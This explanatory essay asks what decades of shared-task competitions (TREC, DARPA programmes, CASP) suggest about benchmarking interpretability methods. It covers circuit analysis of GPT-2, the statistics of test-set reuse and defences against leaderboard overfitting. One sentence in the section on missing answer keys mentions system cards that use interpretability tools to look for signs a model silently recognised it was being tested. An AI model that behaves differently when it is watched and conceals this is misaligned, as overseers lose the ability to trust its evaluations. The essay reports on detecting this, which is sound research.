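# What decades of shared-task competitions suggest about benchmarking interpretability methods

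## What a shared task is and what an interpretability method claims

A shared task is a competition in which many research teams work on one defined problem and the organisers score every entry in the same way. Researchers in information retrieval (the science behind search engines), protein structure prediction and natural language processing have run such competitions since the 1990s. Interpretability research, a younger field that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs, has taken up the format in the past few years. An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained network and returns a claim about how it works inside. New methods appear quickly and their inventors often choose their own tests, so it is hard to tell which ones are improvements. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues make this complaint in *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic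 Interpretability Benchmark.

Older fields had much the same problems before they adopted shared tasks. Whether shared tasks would also help interpretability depends on how the competitions affected those fields and on whether anyone can determine if a claim about a network's internals is correct.

### The parts of a shared task

The organisers of a shared task set a problem, supply data, hold an answer key and choose a metric. In document search, for example, the problem is to take a query and a large collection of documents and put the relevant documents at the top of a list. The data are the collection and the queries. The answer key, against which the organisers score entries, records which documents human assessors judged relevant to each query. The metric is the formula that turns an entry and the key into a number. Two basic metrics for search are precision (the share of returned documents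 that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the system returned). A system can raise its recall by returning more documents, but this usually lowers its precision. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, call such trade-offs uninteresting. Choosing any single measure of performance therefore means deciding which errors matter more.

The official score usually comes from a private test set, a batch of cases that entrants never see. After the deadline, the organisers publish a ranking, which often includes a baseline, a simpler or older method that a new one must beat. In some fields, the organisers have no answer key to hide because nobody has the answer yet. CASP, the long-running protein structure competition, collects blind predictions, which teams submit before they can know the right answer.

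The teams then meet at a workshop, which the founders of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, put near the centre of their design. In her introduction to the first TREC proceedings, which the Language Log post *TREC* (2025) reproduces in part, Donna Harman asked groups to use the same data and evaluation method and then discuss openly how their methods differed. She added that the purpose was to compare a wider variety of techniques than one group could try, not to prove any system superior.

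A static benchmark has fewer parts than a shared task. Its creators publish the data and answer key together, and anyone can score a system themselves, whenever and as often as they like. Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* describes an early example, the Cranfield collection of the 1960s, which had 1,400 abstracts from aerospace engineering articles and 200 queries. An open leaderboard is a public ranking that accepts submissions year-round. It can keep its test cases private, as a shared task does. But entrants learn a little about those cases from each score and can use that in their next attempt, whereas a shared task with one deadline reveals much less.

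Real events mix these forms. Mueller and colleagues set up two leaderboards with a public test set for quick trials and a private one for the official score. A workshop then ran a competition on the same material. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leaderboard stayed open afterwards.

### How common evaluation became a condition of funding

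The format owes much to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Church and Hestness describe an artificial intelligence boom in the late 1970s, then a bust and a long "AI Winter" when money was scarce. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have got funding at the time, at least in America.

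From 1987, DARPA organised most of its speech and language research around formal, quantitative evaluation on well-defined "common task" problems, according to an abstract for a 2011 conference talk published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011). According to the abstract, this began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud". A sponsor who sees only a demonstration staged by the research team can't easily tell a working system from a rehearsed one. A score on data that the team did not choose is harder to fake. The abstract argues that the lasting benefits were instead lower barriers for newcomers and faster communication between groups. That is an insider's assessment, made more than twenty years after the policy began.

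*CSR Corpus Development*, a paper on a DARPA collection of recorded speech, reports that the agency's speech recognition programme placed major emphasis on shared recordings and evaluation from the start. One collection, Resource Management, was used for about five years. DARPA then replaced it with a harder one that had an unlimited vocabulary, natural grammar and spontaneous speech.

Search researchers had their own scientific reason for wanting common tests. They had been running experiments for some thirty years, but the experiments did not build on one another. In 1981 Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of the field, had complained of "a real failure at the detailed level to build one test on another", a passage Harman quoted when introducing TREC. The collections were also tiny. Soboroff puts the largest at about 10,000 documents, and each had its own quirks and bugs. In 1991 DARPA asked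 NIST for a dataset of around a million documents, which would have been something close to a static benchmark. NIST instead proposed a shared task, run as a series of open workshops. NIST would collect and label the documents, the entrants' results would help to decide which documents to label, and each year's lessons would shape the next year's data.

Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

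### One sentence and four kinds of claim

Interpretability methods produce several kinds of claim, and the differences are easiest to see in a single example. A language model is given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Much of the work on it uses GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million parameters, very few by current standards.

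The model splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a further block that processes each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. At the final position, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. To measure how strongly the model favors the right name, researchers subtract the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured this difference on 100,000 sentences with the same pattern. The average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

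**Activation patching** replaces part of the network's internal activity with activity from another input, to see what changes. A researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ only in their names, say Mary and John in one and Anna and Peter in the other, and records the internal activity. The researcher then reruns the Anna sentence, but replaces one attention head's output at the last word with what that head produced in the Mary sentence. If the model then shifts towards "Mary", that head carried information that matters to the choice. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran this test on every head in GPT-2 small. Patching a single head in the layer labelled 9 restored the full difference between the two runs (a recovery of 1.02, where 1 means complete). Patching another, in layer 10, had the opposite effect (−0.54). Such results support the claim that a particular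 head, at a particular word, can change the answer. They don't show what the head's output means or where the head got it.

**A circuit** is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues built theirs by working backwards from the output with a refined form of patching. Their circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main line runs as follows:

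1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has already occurred, and where.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up that signal and steer the next group of heads away from both occurrences of "John".
3. Also at "to", name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

This is a much bigger claim than a patching result, since it gives an algorithm and assigns its steps to parts of the network. To check it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average over sentences with three unrelated names. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. Such percentages measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reproduces the network's own behaviour under such interventions.

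The same paper shows that a circuit with a good faithfulness score can still respond differently from the full model when heads are removed. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-mover heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added those backup heads to the circuit, but a deliberate search still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 87% of the original logit difference.

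**A probe** is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector at one layer, W and b are the numbers the researcher fits, and g turns the result into a prediction. In this sentence, the property could be any of the attributes named in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024): the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), or which of the two comes first. If a linear probe predicts the indirect object from layer 5 almost perfectly, the information is present there in a form that a linear formula can extract, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.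 A more powerful probe makes the result harder to interpret, because the probe can compute the property itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a 2018 warning about this risk from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema.

**A sparse autoencoder feature** comes from a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, with every fᵢ ≥ 0 and most of them zero.

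Each direction dᵢ is a feature, a unit meant to match a concept. A sparse autoencoder is thus one kind of featuriser, a function that re-expresses a network's internal activity in such units. Researchers choose the property that a probe looks for, but they don't choose which concepts a sparse autoencoder should find. Munigety trained a small sparse autoencoder on sentences of the Mary and John type and found a feature for each of the sixteen names in the data. The "Mary" feature is strongly active when Mary receives something and much weaker when she gives something.

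The model may not store "the receiver is Mary" only in that feature, because two results suggest that the name also reaches the output by other routes. Removing the feature took only 0.97 off a logit difference that averages about 3.7. Removing fifteen name features together left the model right on 98% of the test sentences. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, since each feature belongs to one name and most of the fifteen have little bearing on any given sentence.

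Features can also correct a circuit. Wang and colleagues knew that their duplicate-token heads, and some others, passed on a signal about the position of the first "John", but not how the network encoded it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found features that respond to a repeated name according to whether it first appeared before or after the word "and". In "Mary and John", "John" comes after. They tested this by patching in activity from altered sentences. When the sentences had new names and extra filler text but kept the same order around "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", only 43% remained.

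More recent methods return ordinary prose. Munigety describes natural-language autoencoders, in which one language model puts an activation into words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from those words. The output is easy to read, but it sometimes makes claims about the input that can be checked and are wrong, and further training does not reduce the rate of these errors.

### The missing answer key

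Laboratories can measure a protein's structure, so a predicted structure can be judged by how close it is to the measured one. A document's relevance to a query is more subjective, and two people may disagree about it, but an assessor can read the document and decide, and that decision becomes the answer key. A neural network's operators can record every weight and activation without error, but nobody has the true account of what those numbers jointly do, at the level of description people want. Mueller and colleagues say of circuits that if they knew the true one, they could compute precision and recall, as search researchers do.

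Published explanations by human experts proved an unreliable substitute for an answer key when Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They took six published circuit analyses, two of them on indirect object identification, and scored an AI agent on whether it reached the same explanations. The agent did fairly well, but the test exposed problems with the key. One study had labelled a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the word just before. On 150 samples of general text, that head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. The language model behind the agent also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses. Kissane and colleagues' finding about "and" raises a further doubt, because a judge who marked entries against the 2022 account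 of the Mary and John circuit could not have credited the better description of the position signal.

The gap is widest where the methods would be most useful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites the system cards (reports that developers publish alongside a model) for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, which describe using interpretability tools to look for, among other things, signs that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. Evaluators have no independent way to check such a finding, and if they did, they would have little need for the tool. The paper therefore recommends proxies, which are questions of the same form whose answers evaluators can check another way, but concedes that a proxy is useful only to the extent that it overlaps with the real use.

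Two other substitutes recur in existing competitions. Organisers can score an explanation by its faithfulness, which needs no key but rewards whatever the chosen intervention happens to measure. Or they can use a planted answer, a mechanism or behaviour they built into the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two ways to plant a mechanism: compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, or force a chosen mechanism on an ordinary network during training. Organisers then know the key for certain, but a method that finds planted mechanisms may not find those that arise without planting.

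### Three effects and the evidence for each

People who run or criticise shared tasks credit them with speeding up progress, and blame them for narrowing the range of methods and for rewarding systems fitted to the test. All three effects can occur in the same field at once, and showing each one requires a different kind of evidence.

A rising curve of winning scores is weak evidence of faster progress. Later systems may have adapted to the test, later tests may have been easier, or the whole field may have gained from cheaper computing that would have arrived anyway. Rerunning old systems on new data helps separate better methods from easier tests. Crediting the competition itself requires some comparison with what would have happened without it, such as progress on a related problem that had no shared task. Nobody has randomly assigned research fields to hold competitions or not, so the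 evidence will always be indirect. Testimony from organisers and funders is some evidence, but they have reasons to view the competitions favourably.

If competitions lead to **fewer kinds of method**, the decline should be measurable, either by counting the distinct approaches among each year's entries or by checking how heavily a field's papers concentrate on a few datasets. But a decline isn't necessarily harmful, because a competition that exposes weak methods ought to reduce their number, and convergence on the best approach is a success. Showing harm requires further evidence, such as an approach that researchers dropped because of poor early scores and that later proved superior. Church, who helped to bring statistical methods back into language research in the 1990s, wrote in 2011 that the revivalists had wanted only a seat at the table and that now "there is no longer much room for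 anything else". That is one participant's impression, but it comes from someone who had promoted the methods that became dominant.

**Test-set overfitting** means gains on a reused test set that vanish on fresh cases drawn in the same way. It is the easiest of the three effects to test for. Researchers collect new cases by the original method, run the old systems on them and compare the scores. A drop across all systems does not prove overfitting, because the new cases may just be harder. The signs of overfitting are that the most heavily tuned systems lose the most, or that the ranking changes.

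Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, and a fresh test set cannot detect a lack of it. In the Mary and John task, for example, a few lines of code that pick whichever name occurs only once will complete every sentence of the pattern, whatever the names. That code will pass any number of fresh test sets without tracking who gave what to whom. Mueller and colleagues put unseen names and objects into their private test set, which protects against methods fitted to particular words. But more sentences from the same template can't show whether a high score reflects a correct account of the network.

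## What statistical theory predicts when a test set is reused

Statisticians can calculate how far a score may be from a system's true performance, given the size of the test set and the number of times entrants have been scored on it. The answer changes sharply once entrants use their earlier scores to guide new submissions.

### Scores for entries fixed in advance

Suppose an entry would answer 80% of all possible questions of some type correctly. The organisers cannot ask them all, so they draw n questions at random and use the entry's score on those as an estimate. The estimate varies from draw to draw, and its typical error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true score. For this entry, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 5.7 points with 50. Across many possible draws the errors average out to zero, provided that the entry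 does not depend on which questions the organisers drew, as is the case when nobody has used the test set before.

With many entries, some will probably be luckier or unluckier than that. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for this case. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one fixed entry's score misses its true value by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k entries misses by that much can't exceed the sum of the k separate chances, which is 2ke^(−2ε²n). This second step is the union bound. Setting the total equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives:

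ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores lie within ε of their true values. For k = 100 entries and δ = 0.05, 2k/δ is 4,000, and its natural logarithm is about 8.3. With 1,000 questions, ε is √(8.3/2,000), or about 6 points. With 50 questions, ε is about 29 points, so an entry that scores 80% could have a true score of 51% and still be within the bound.

The margin grows slowly with the number of entries because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 widens the margin on 1,000 questions from 6.4 points to 8.0. The bound is also cautious. It holds no matter how similar the entries are, and most scores will be much closer to the truth than ε.

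### The winner's curse

Ranking entries adds a bias even if every entrant submits once and sees no scores beforehand. When many entries have noisy scores, the top one is probably both good and lucky, and the luck will not carry over to new questions. The top score is therefore too high on average, although each score taken alone is unbiased. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives an extreme case. A program that predicts 20 flips of a fair coin has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. If 1,000 independent programs enter, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. The organisers would then announce a coin-flip predictor with 90% accuracy, even though nobody had cheated or reused any data.

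On real leaderboards the effect is smaller, but it is often as large as the gaps that people celebrate. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated the effect by drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models on each sample. They measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, and rescaled the result to the full benchmark's size. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 ranked models, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were under 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

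Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Among closely matched entries, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Keeping the test set private does not reduce the bias, because private questions are also a random sample. A shared task with a single deadline is therefore still subject to the winner's curse, and its organisers should report which entries they can't tell apart. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading group of such entries contained 13 models.

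### What changes when entrants adapt

When an entrant to an open leaderboard revises a system after seeing its score, the next entry depends on the particular questions in the test set. Once a team has done this, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains, the team's public score can keep rising while the true performance of its model does not. (A holdout is data that researchers keep back for testing.)

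Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, show that the earlier calculation fails when an entrant chooses each entry in response to earlier scores. A score on n questions can take n + 1 values, from none right to all right, and the entrant might respond to each value with a different second entry. Each of those can receive n + 1 different scores, and so on. After k rounds, the entrant might have submitted any of up to (n + 1)^k different entries, depending on which questions were drawn, and the union bound has to cover all of them. The logarithm of (n + 1)^k is k ln(n + 1), so the possible error grows roughly as √(k/n) instead of √((ln k)/n). For 100 rounds on 1,000 questions, it rises from 6 points to 59.

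A guarantee that weak doesn't prove that scores will go wrong, but Blum and Hardt describe an attack that makes them go wrong. The task is to give yes-or-no answers that match a hidden list, and the entrant knows nothing about the subject:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Look at the scores. All are near 50%, and about half are slightly above it by luck.
3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%.
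4. For each question, submit the majority answer among the remaining lists.

Each surviving list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 questions and the entrant submits 500 random lists. The surviving lists are right on about 50.6% of the questions on average, and a majority vote of about 250 of them will score about 58%, even though it is still right only half the time on questions outside the leaderboard. If the entrant had fixed all 501 entries in advance, the earlier bound would have guaranteed with at least 95% probability that every score was within 3.5 points of the entry's true accuracy.

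Only the last of these submissions uses feedback. Kaggle, which hosts prediction competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this does not prevent the attack, which works with any rounding finer than about 1/√n (1.6 points here). Hardt and Recht point out that the procedure resembles ensembling, the ordinary practice of combining several models into one. An entrant who combines the models that scored best on the leaderboard is doing something similar, perhaps without intending to game it.

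The attack is weaker when each question has many possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst possible bias falls as the number of answer categories rises.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is to tell entrants less. They begin by asking less of the leaderboard: it has to be accurate about the best entry so far, but it need not give an accurate score for every entry. They define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published best score and the true score of the best entry submitted by then. Their mechanism, the Ladder, uses error rates, so lower is better. The organisers choose a margin η and proceed as follows:

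1. They compute a new entry's error rate on the private test set.
2. If it is lower than the published best by more than η, they publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
3. Otherwise they publish the old best again. The entrant learns only that the entry did not clear the margin.

An error rate can't fall below zero, so the published best can improve only about 1/η times. With a margin η of 5 points, that is about 20 times, even if thousands of entries arrive. All other replies repeat the old best. The whole history of replies therefore fits into roughly (1/η)·log(k/η) bits. The union bound then has to cover far fewer entries that the entrant might have submitted, so it becomes useful again.

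Choosing the margin involves a trade-off. A wide margin reveals little, but the leaderboard can lag behind real improvements by as much as η. A narrow margin follows improvements closely and leaks more. Balancing the two gives Blum and Hardt's result. For a suitable η, with high probability,

leaderboard error ≤ C · (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

where C is a constant. The number of submissions is back inside a logarithm. The price is the cube root, which makes the bound shrink more slowly as the test set grows. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, n^(−1/3) is 10 points for 1,000 questions and 27 points for 50, so the guarantee means little for a small test set. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), a follow-up paper, improved the rate to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. No method can do better than about √(log k/n), even when the entries are fixed in advance.

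Organisers may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically. It publishes a new score only if the entry beats the current best by more than the standard error of the difference between them. They call the underlying significance test primarily heuristic, but this version showed only a small bias under the random-list attack on 4,000 questions. They also reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the top ten barely changed. Entrants had hardly overfitted in that contest, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does little harm to an accurate ranking, but not how much it would improve one distorted by overfitting.

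The protection has known gaps. If one entrant holds several accounts, the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). Leaderboards that report several criteria are a more serious problem. An entry that is unremarkable overall can still be the best under some weighting of the criteria, and each new best reveals information about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the number of test questions needed rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant times log k, the test set has to grow as √k to stay reliable, which is as bad as giving every entry an accurate score.

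Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their program submitted random rules for choosing which of two models would answer each question, then combined the promising rules by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard released an entry's separate scores unless an earlier entry was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. In 95% of trials with this version, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The same thing happened in just under half of trials when the leaderboard released only new overall records. The attacks used 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the other, far more than most competitions allow, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. An interpretability leaderboard that scores each method separately on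 several networks and tasks gives this more detailed kind of feedback.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, approach the problem from the side of a single analyst who has training data to explore freely and a holdout set for checking the results. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout:

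1. The analyst asks about some quantity, such as a model's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout computes it on both sets and compares the two values, using a threshold with a little random noise added.
3. If the values agree to within the threshold, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the holdout agrees.
4. If they disagree, it returns the holdout value plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

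The noise ensures that no single holdout item has much influence on any answer, a property called differential privacy. This makes it hard for the analyst to overfit to the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues proved that the analyst can ask a number of questions exponentially large in n, as long as the number that expose overfitting stays below roughly n².

In their demonstration, the training and holdout sets each have 10,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes, and every label is a coin flip. The analyst keeps attributes whose correlation with the label is large enough and has the same sign in both sets, then builds a classifier from the 500 strongest. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%, yet this one scores over 63% on both sets. When the analyst accesses the holdout through Thresholdout, the same procedure no longer overfits it, and the reported accuracy is off by at most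 about 4 points, the threshold they chose. When they made 20 attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. They set the threshold and noise lower than their proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover this experiment, but the results are evidence that the method works in practice.

A competition with both a public and a private test set, like the one Mueller and colleagues built for interpretability, already has the two datasets that Thresholdout needs. The organisers could confirm an entry's public score when its private score agrees, and use their budget only on entries where the two differ.

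### What the theory leaves out

These results describe the worst case, and ordinary reuse seems to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than one hundred Kaggle competitions and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting. Hardt and Recht suggest two reasons. Real models tend to get the same questions right, so they produce far fewer patterns of answers than random lists do. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements on the previous best, which roughly imitates the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a related idea from Arora and Zhang, who estimate overfitting by how much information it takes to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but nothing that could have leaked from the test set. Relatively few models can have short descriptions, so the union bound over them is tight.

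All the formulas also assume that the test questions are independent draws from the population of interest, so n is easy to overstate. If researchers test an interpretability method on 1,000 sentences in one network, n is 1,000 for a claim about that network and that type of sentence, but only 1 for a claim about how well the method works across networks.

The formulas also don't account for whether the metric is the right one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) classes adaptive reuse as a failure of generalisation, because reuse breaks the requirement that the tested model be independent of the test data. Generalisation is only one step in the argument from a score to a scientific conclusion.

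## Thirty years of blind protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the folded shape may take months or years. Researchers have therefore tried for half a century to compute the shape from the sequence. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested their methods every two years since 1994. It saw early failures, about fourteen years of near standstill and then a sudden success, which makes it a good case for studying what a competition can do for a field.

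### How CASP works

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did poorly in practice. According to Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, some of the reported successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structure. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, started CASP with colleagues to get an objective test. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, describe the procedure as it stood in the seventh round, in 2006:

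1. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures that they have solved, or soon will, but have not made public.
2. The organisers release the amino acid sequence of each such protein, called a target. Automatic servers have 48 hours to return a structure, and human teams usually have three weeks. A team may submit up to five models, but most of the weight falls on the one it names as its best.
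3. A data centre compares the models with the measured structures and calculates scores.
4. Independent assessors interpret the results. They don't learn which teams they are judging until they have presented their conclusions to one another and to the organisers.
5. The teams, assessors and organisers meet to discuss the outcome, and a journal publishes the assessors' papers along with some from the more successful teams.

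Every round has new targets and nobody sees a score before the deadline, so entrants do not accumulate the feedback that can mislead them on an open leaderboard. This requires a constant supply of unpublished structures. In 2006 the organisers released 104 sequences and got 95 usable targets. Two structures never arrived, four became public too early, and the assessors rejected three for poor quality.

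### The main score

CASP's main measure of accuracy is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), which dates from the third round in 1998. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how far each residue (each amino acid in the chain) is from its proper place, using one particular carbon atom as the marker. It then works out the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and averages the four percentages:

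GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Suppose a model of a 200-residue protein puts 90 residues within 1 ångström of the right position, 130 within 2, 160 within 4 and 180 within 8. Its score is the average of those four percentages (45, 65, 80 and 90), which is 70. As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues treat a score of about 20 as largely random, 50 as the right overall fold, and 70 as accurate both overall and locally. Above 80 the details are increasingly right, and above 95 a model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

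The older alternative, root-mean-square deviation, squares every error before averaging, so a few large errors dominate it. If half of a model's residues are exactly right and the other half are 20 ångströms off, its deviation is about 14 ångströms, the same as for a model in which every residue is 14 ångströms off. GDT_TS gives the half-right model 50 and the other zero.

When models became good enough to differ mainly in fine detail, the organisers added a stricter version, GDT_HA, with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 40 residues in the example are within 0.5 ångströms, the model's GDT_HA is 52.5.

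The assessors don't have to accept the ranking that these formulas produce. In 2006, those judging proteins without a known relative used GDT_TS to draw up a shortlist, but had to inspect the models by eye to rank them. Another assessor, Randy Read, tested whether models were good enough for molecular replacement, in which crystallographers use an approximate structure to help interpret X-ray data. A team that had tuned its models to GDT_TS could not have known that Read would use this test. Giving assessors this freedom also makes the results depend on their judgement, which is a good reason to hide the teams' names from them.

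### From near-random models to AlphaFold

The organisers wrote of the first round that "plenty went wrong with these predictions". The only reliable source of information was a template, the known structure of a related protein. For targets without one, the predictions were essentially random. Even with one, teams struggled to produce a model closer to the target than the template itself, and attempts to improve models with physical energy calculations seemed to make them worse. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0" after the second round.

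Over the next three rounds, better search tools found more distantly related proteins to use as templates. Between 1994 and 2006, the quality of a typical model based on a moderately close template roughly doubled, as measured by GDT_TS. But Lupas and colleagues conclude that overall progress largely stopped after the 2002 round and did not resume until 2016. Participation grew from 35 groups in 1994 to 253 in 2006, so a shortage of entrants can't explain the stall.

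Some things improved during the standstill. By Moult and colleagues' count, the number of models that beat the best available template by about 10% or more rose from none in 2002 to four in 2004 and seven in 2006. Automatic servers were also catching up with human experts, which mattered to biologists with thousands of sequences to model. But template-free methods, which had caused excitement in 2000, seemed to have "run out of steam".

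The idea that ended the standstill had been around since CASP began. Two residues that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, so researchers can predict contacts by looking for this pattern in the aligned sequences of many related proteins. Enough correct contacts would reveal the fold. Early methods examined one pair of positions at a time and could not separate direct contacts from indirect associations. In 2007 the CASP organisers reported little sign of progress in the contact prediction category. They kept it because some participants were convinced it would matter in the long run.

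From around 2010, researchers used direct coupling analysis, which considers all pairs of residues at once, to identify direct contacts much more accurately. In 2017 researchers showed that deep learning could extract good contact maps from fewer related sequences and also estimate distances. Leading groups used this approach in 2018, and the GDT_TS of the best models for hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60.

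One of those groups was a newcomer, Alphabet's artificial intelligence laboratory DeepMind. Its program, AlphaFold, turned the predicted distances into an energy function specific to each protein, then searched for the shape with the lowest energy. AlphaFold won by a larger margin than usual, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold2, reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Lupas and colleagues place this score in the experimental range, although it is just below the 95 they give for experimental accuracy. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60. The first AlphaFold had predicted distances and then fitted a structure to them in a separate step. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 as a single network from sequence to structure, so training could improve the final structure directly. The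 network also used attention, a technique from language processing, to weight related sequences by relevance and repeatedly update those weights.

The assessors, who knew the winner only as group 427, were suspicious. One of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data on a protein from a single-celled organism but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so there was no answer to leak. AlphaFold2's model, which later scored about 80, let the laboratory solve the structure readily by molecular replacement. The next-best models, at about 55, had the right overall fold but too many local errors to be much help. This was a stronger check than another high score, because the model had to be right for the laboratory to solve the structure with it. The equivalent for an interpretability method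 would be an open practical problem with a network that could be solved only with a correct account of how the network works.

### A plateau and a shared engine

The sixteenth round, in 2024, drew 110 research groups using 200 methods on 101 targets. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that accuracy for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold3 by then. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that, for every target, at least one group predicted the correct fold.

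This plateau has a different cause from the earlier one. Between 2002 and 2016, the models were far from the measured structures and did not get much closer. By 2024, most were about as close as the uncertainty in the measurements allowed, so the test could no longer measure much improvement. Most of the remaining weak results came from large proteins. Of the 21 targets or parts of targets whose best score was below 90, only three came from proteins shorter than 500 residues.

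Most of the 200 methods, and especially the successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold. The best groups usually did slightly better than AlphaFold alone by generating more candidate structures, choosing related sequences more carefully or adding older physics-based techniques. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent approaches. Copying was already common in 2020, when 12 of the 20 top-ranked groups for the protein from Lupas's laboratory submitted a structure from the same public server, run by Tencent. Some made minor changes first.

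The organisers made sharing easier in 2024. A group called MassiveFold gave all participants about 8,000 AlphaFold-based models for many of the targets. This helped some weaker groups but generally did not lead to more accurate structures. If the aim is to give biologists good models, it does little harm for everyone to adopt the best tool for single proteins, but it is less clear that this is true for problems on which that tool fails.

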